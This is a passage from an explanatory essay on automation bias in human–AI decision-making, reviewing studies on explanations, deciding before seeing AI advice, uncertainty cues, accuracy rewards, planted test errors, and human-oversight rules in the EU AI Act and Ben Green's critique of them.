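People can also be reassured by details that don't indicate whether an AI is right. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw the AI's separate conclusion from each source. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two conclusions agreed. Participants still followed the AI more when they saw agreement, and they made no use of disagreement. Written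 explanations raised participants' accuracy, but again by making them follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

Explanations can improve people's accuracy even when people accept more of a tool's errors. Suppose a tool answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 750 right, and explanations lead people to accept another 10% of its right answers and another 10% of its wrong ones. They accept 75 more right answers and 25 more wrong ones, so they make 50 fewer mistakes overall, but the explanations haven't helped them catch the tool's errors.

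An explanation makes an error easier to find when it points to something the reader can check without the tool. "No known conditions" was a useful explanation because asking the woman one question would have disproved it. A link to a source can help in the same way. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect answers, while sources made people more likely to rely on correct answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. A highlighted patch on an X-ray is harder to use because the doctor still has to work out whether the patch matters.

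The checking-effort rule helps explain the difference. A reason the reader can verify makes checking easier or more likely to find the error, but a fluent reason she cannot verify may only lower her estimate of how likely an error is, which makes checking seem less worthwhile. This is consistent with Romeo and Conti's (2025) review of 35 studies, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, which found that explanations often fail to reduce automation bias and recommends designs that get people to verify the output themselves.

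### Deciding before seeing the advice

If people rarely check a tool's answer once they have seen it, a hospital could require them to reach their own answer first. The nurse would have to examine the woman and enter a level before the software showed its own. If the two levels differed, the nurse would know that either she or the software might be wrong.

The best-known trial of this idea is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos. They asked 199 people online to choose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to choose before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation at once. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. The designs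 were also less helpful to people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help most.

Wrong AI advice can still mislead people who make their own decision first. In the aircraft identification experiment, cadets and members of the public gave their own answer before seeing any advice, and a wrong AI answer still changed some people's minds. The experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately, so it does not measure how many more people would have followed wrong advice if they had seen it from the start.

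People who have already chosen an answer may also hold on to it when it is wrong. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnoses when doctors saw them before forming a first hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. Deciding first may therefore protect people from bad advice by making them less responsive to all advice. With a tool that is usually better than its users, this could cause more errors than it prevents.

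Making a judgement before seeing the AI's also takes time in every case, even when the tool is right. Choosing a triage level takes a minute, but someone who had to write her own summary of a long document before seeing the AI's would gain little from the AI. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested such strategies on choices with a right and a wrong option, and less on writing and similar work. A hospital could limit the extra time by requiring this step for one patient in ten, which would also give it a steady supply of independent judgements to compare with the tool's. Giving each case to either the AI or a person, as the radiologist study proposed, avoids the problem because the two never work on the same case.

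### Uncertainty, rewards and test errors

A tool that shows which of its answers are uncertain lets people focus their checks where they are most useful. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites a study in which people followed fewer wrong answers when the AI began with words such as "I'm not sure, but...", although the effect depended on the wording. Such phrases help only if they appear more often in wrong answers than in right ones. Displaying high confidence can also draw attention away from an error, as the triage tool's 1% would have done. The fact-checkers in the earlier experiment made less effort when the AI seemed sure.

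Another approach is to pay people for accuracy, which should make them check more if the checking-effort rule is right. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. People answered 27% of the questions correctly without the model and 9% with it. Rewarding accuracy raised the score with the model to 16%, which reversed less than half of the drop.

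Managers can also plant errors so that reviewers encounter them more often. Airport security inserts images of weapons into X-rays of harmless bags to keep screeners alert and see what they miss. If a hospital added 30 planted errors to tool B's 1,000 outputs, reviewers would face 50 errors in 1,030 outputs. By the earlier calculation, checking an output would then be worth about $4.37 to a reviewer instead of $1.80, if missing a planted error cost her as much as missing a real one. Staff would have to review 30 more outputs, and someone would have to remove every planted error before it affected a patient. This benefit is only a prediction of the model, so the hospital should try the method on old cases first.

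### Human oversight in law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, their own tendency to rely on the system too much.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws.

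Most participants in the third warning experiment knew that the AI made mistakes, and many followed it anyway, which suggests that awareness alone is a weak safeguard. Vicente and Matute also observe that current laws do not define adequate supervision or specify which skills supervisors need.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. He also argued that requiring oversight gives an agency a reason to adopt a tool it would otherwise have had to reject as too unreliable, and shifts the blame for errors from the agency and the developer to the person overseeing the tool. Green proposed that agencies should have to show that a tool is suitable for the decision, and that the planned oversight works,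 before they use it.

Defenders of human oversight can argue that it works when reviewers have enough time, independent information and the authority to disagree. The best evidence for this comes from the call workers in Allegheny County, who had their own information about each family. The triage nurse had the authority to change the level, but she had little time and no access to the other hospital's records. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it sets no minimum time per decision.

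The reply answers the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms at all, but it does not refute Green's proposal, because someone still has to check whether the conditions hold in a particular workplace. Before buying the triage tool, a hospital could give its nurses 200 old cases under normal time pressure, with 20 of the triage levels known to be wrong, and count how many wrong levels they corrected and how many correct ones they changed. If the nurses missed half of the wrong levels, the hospital could not use their oversight as a reason to accept a tool that was unsafe without it.
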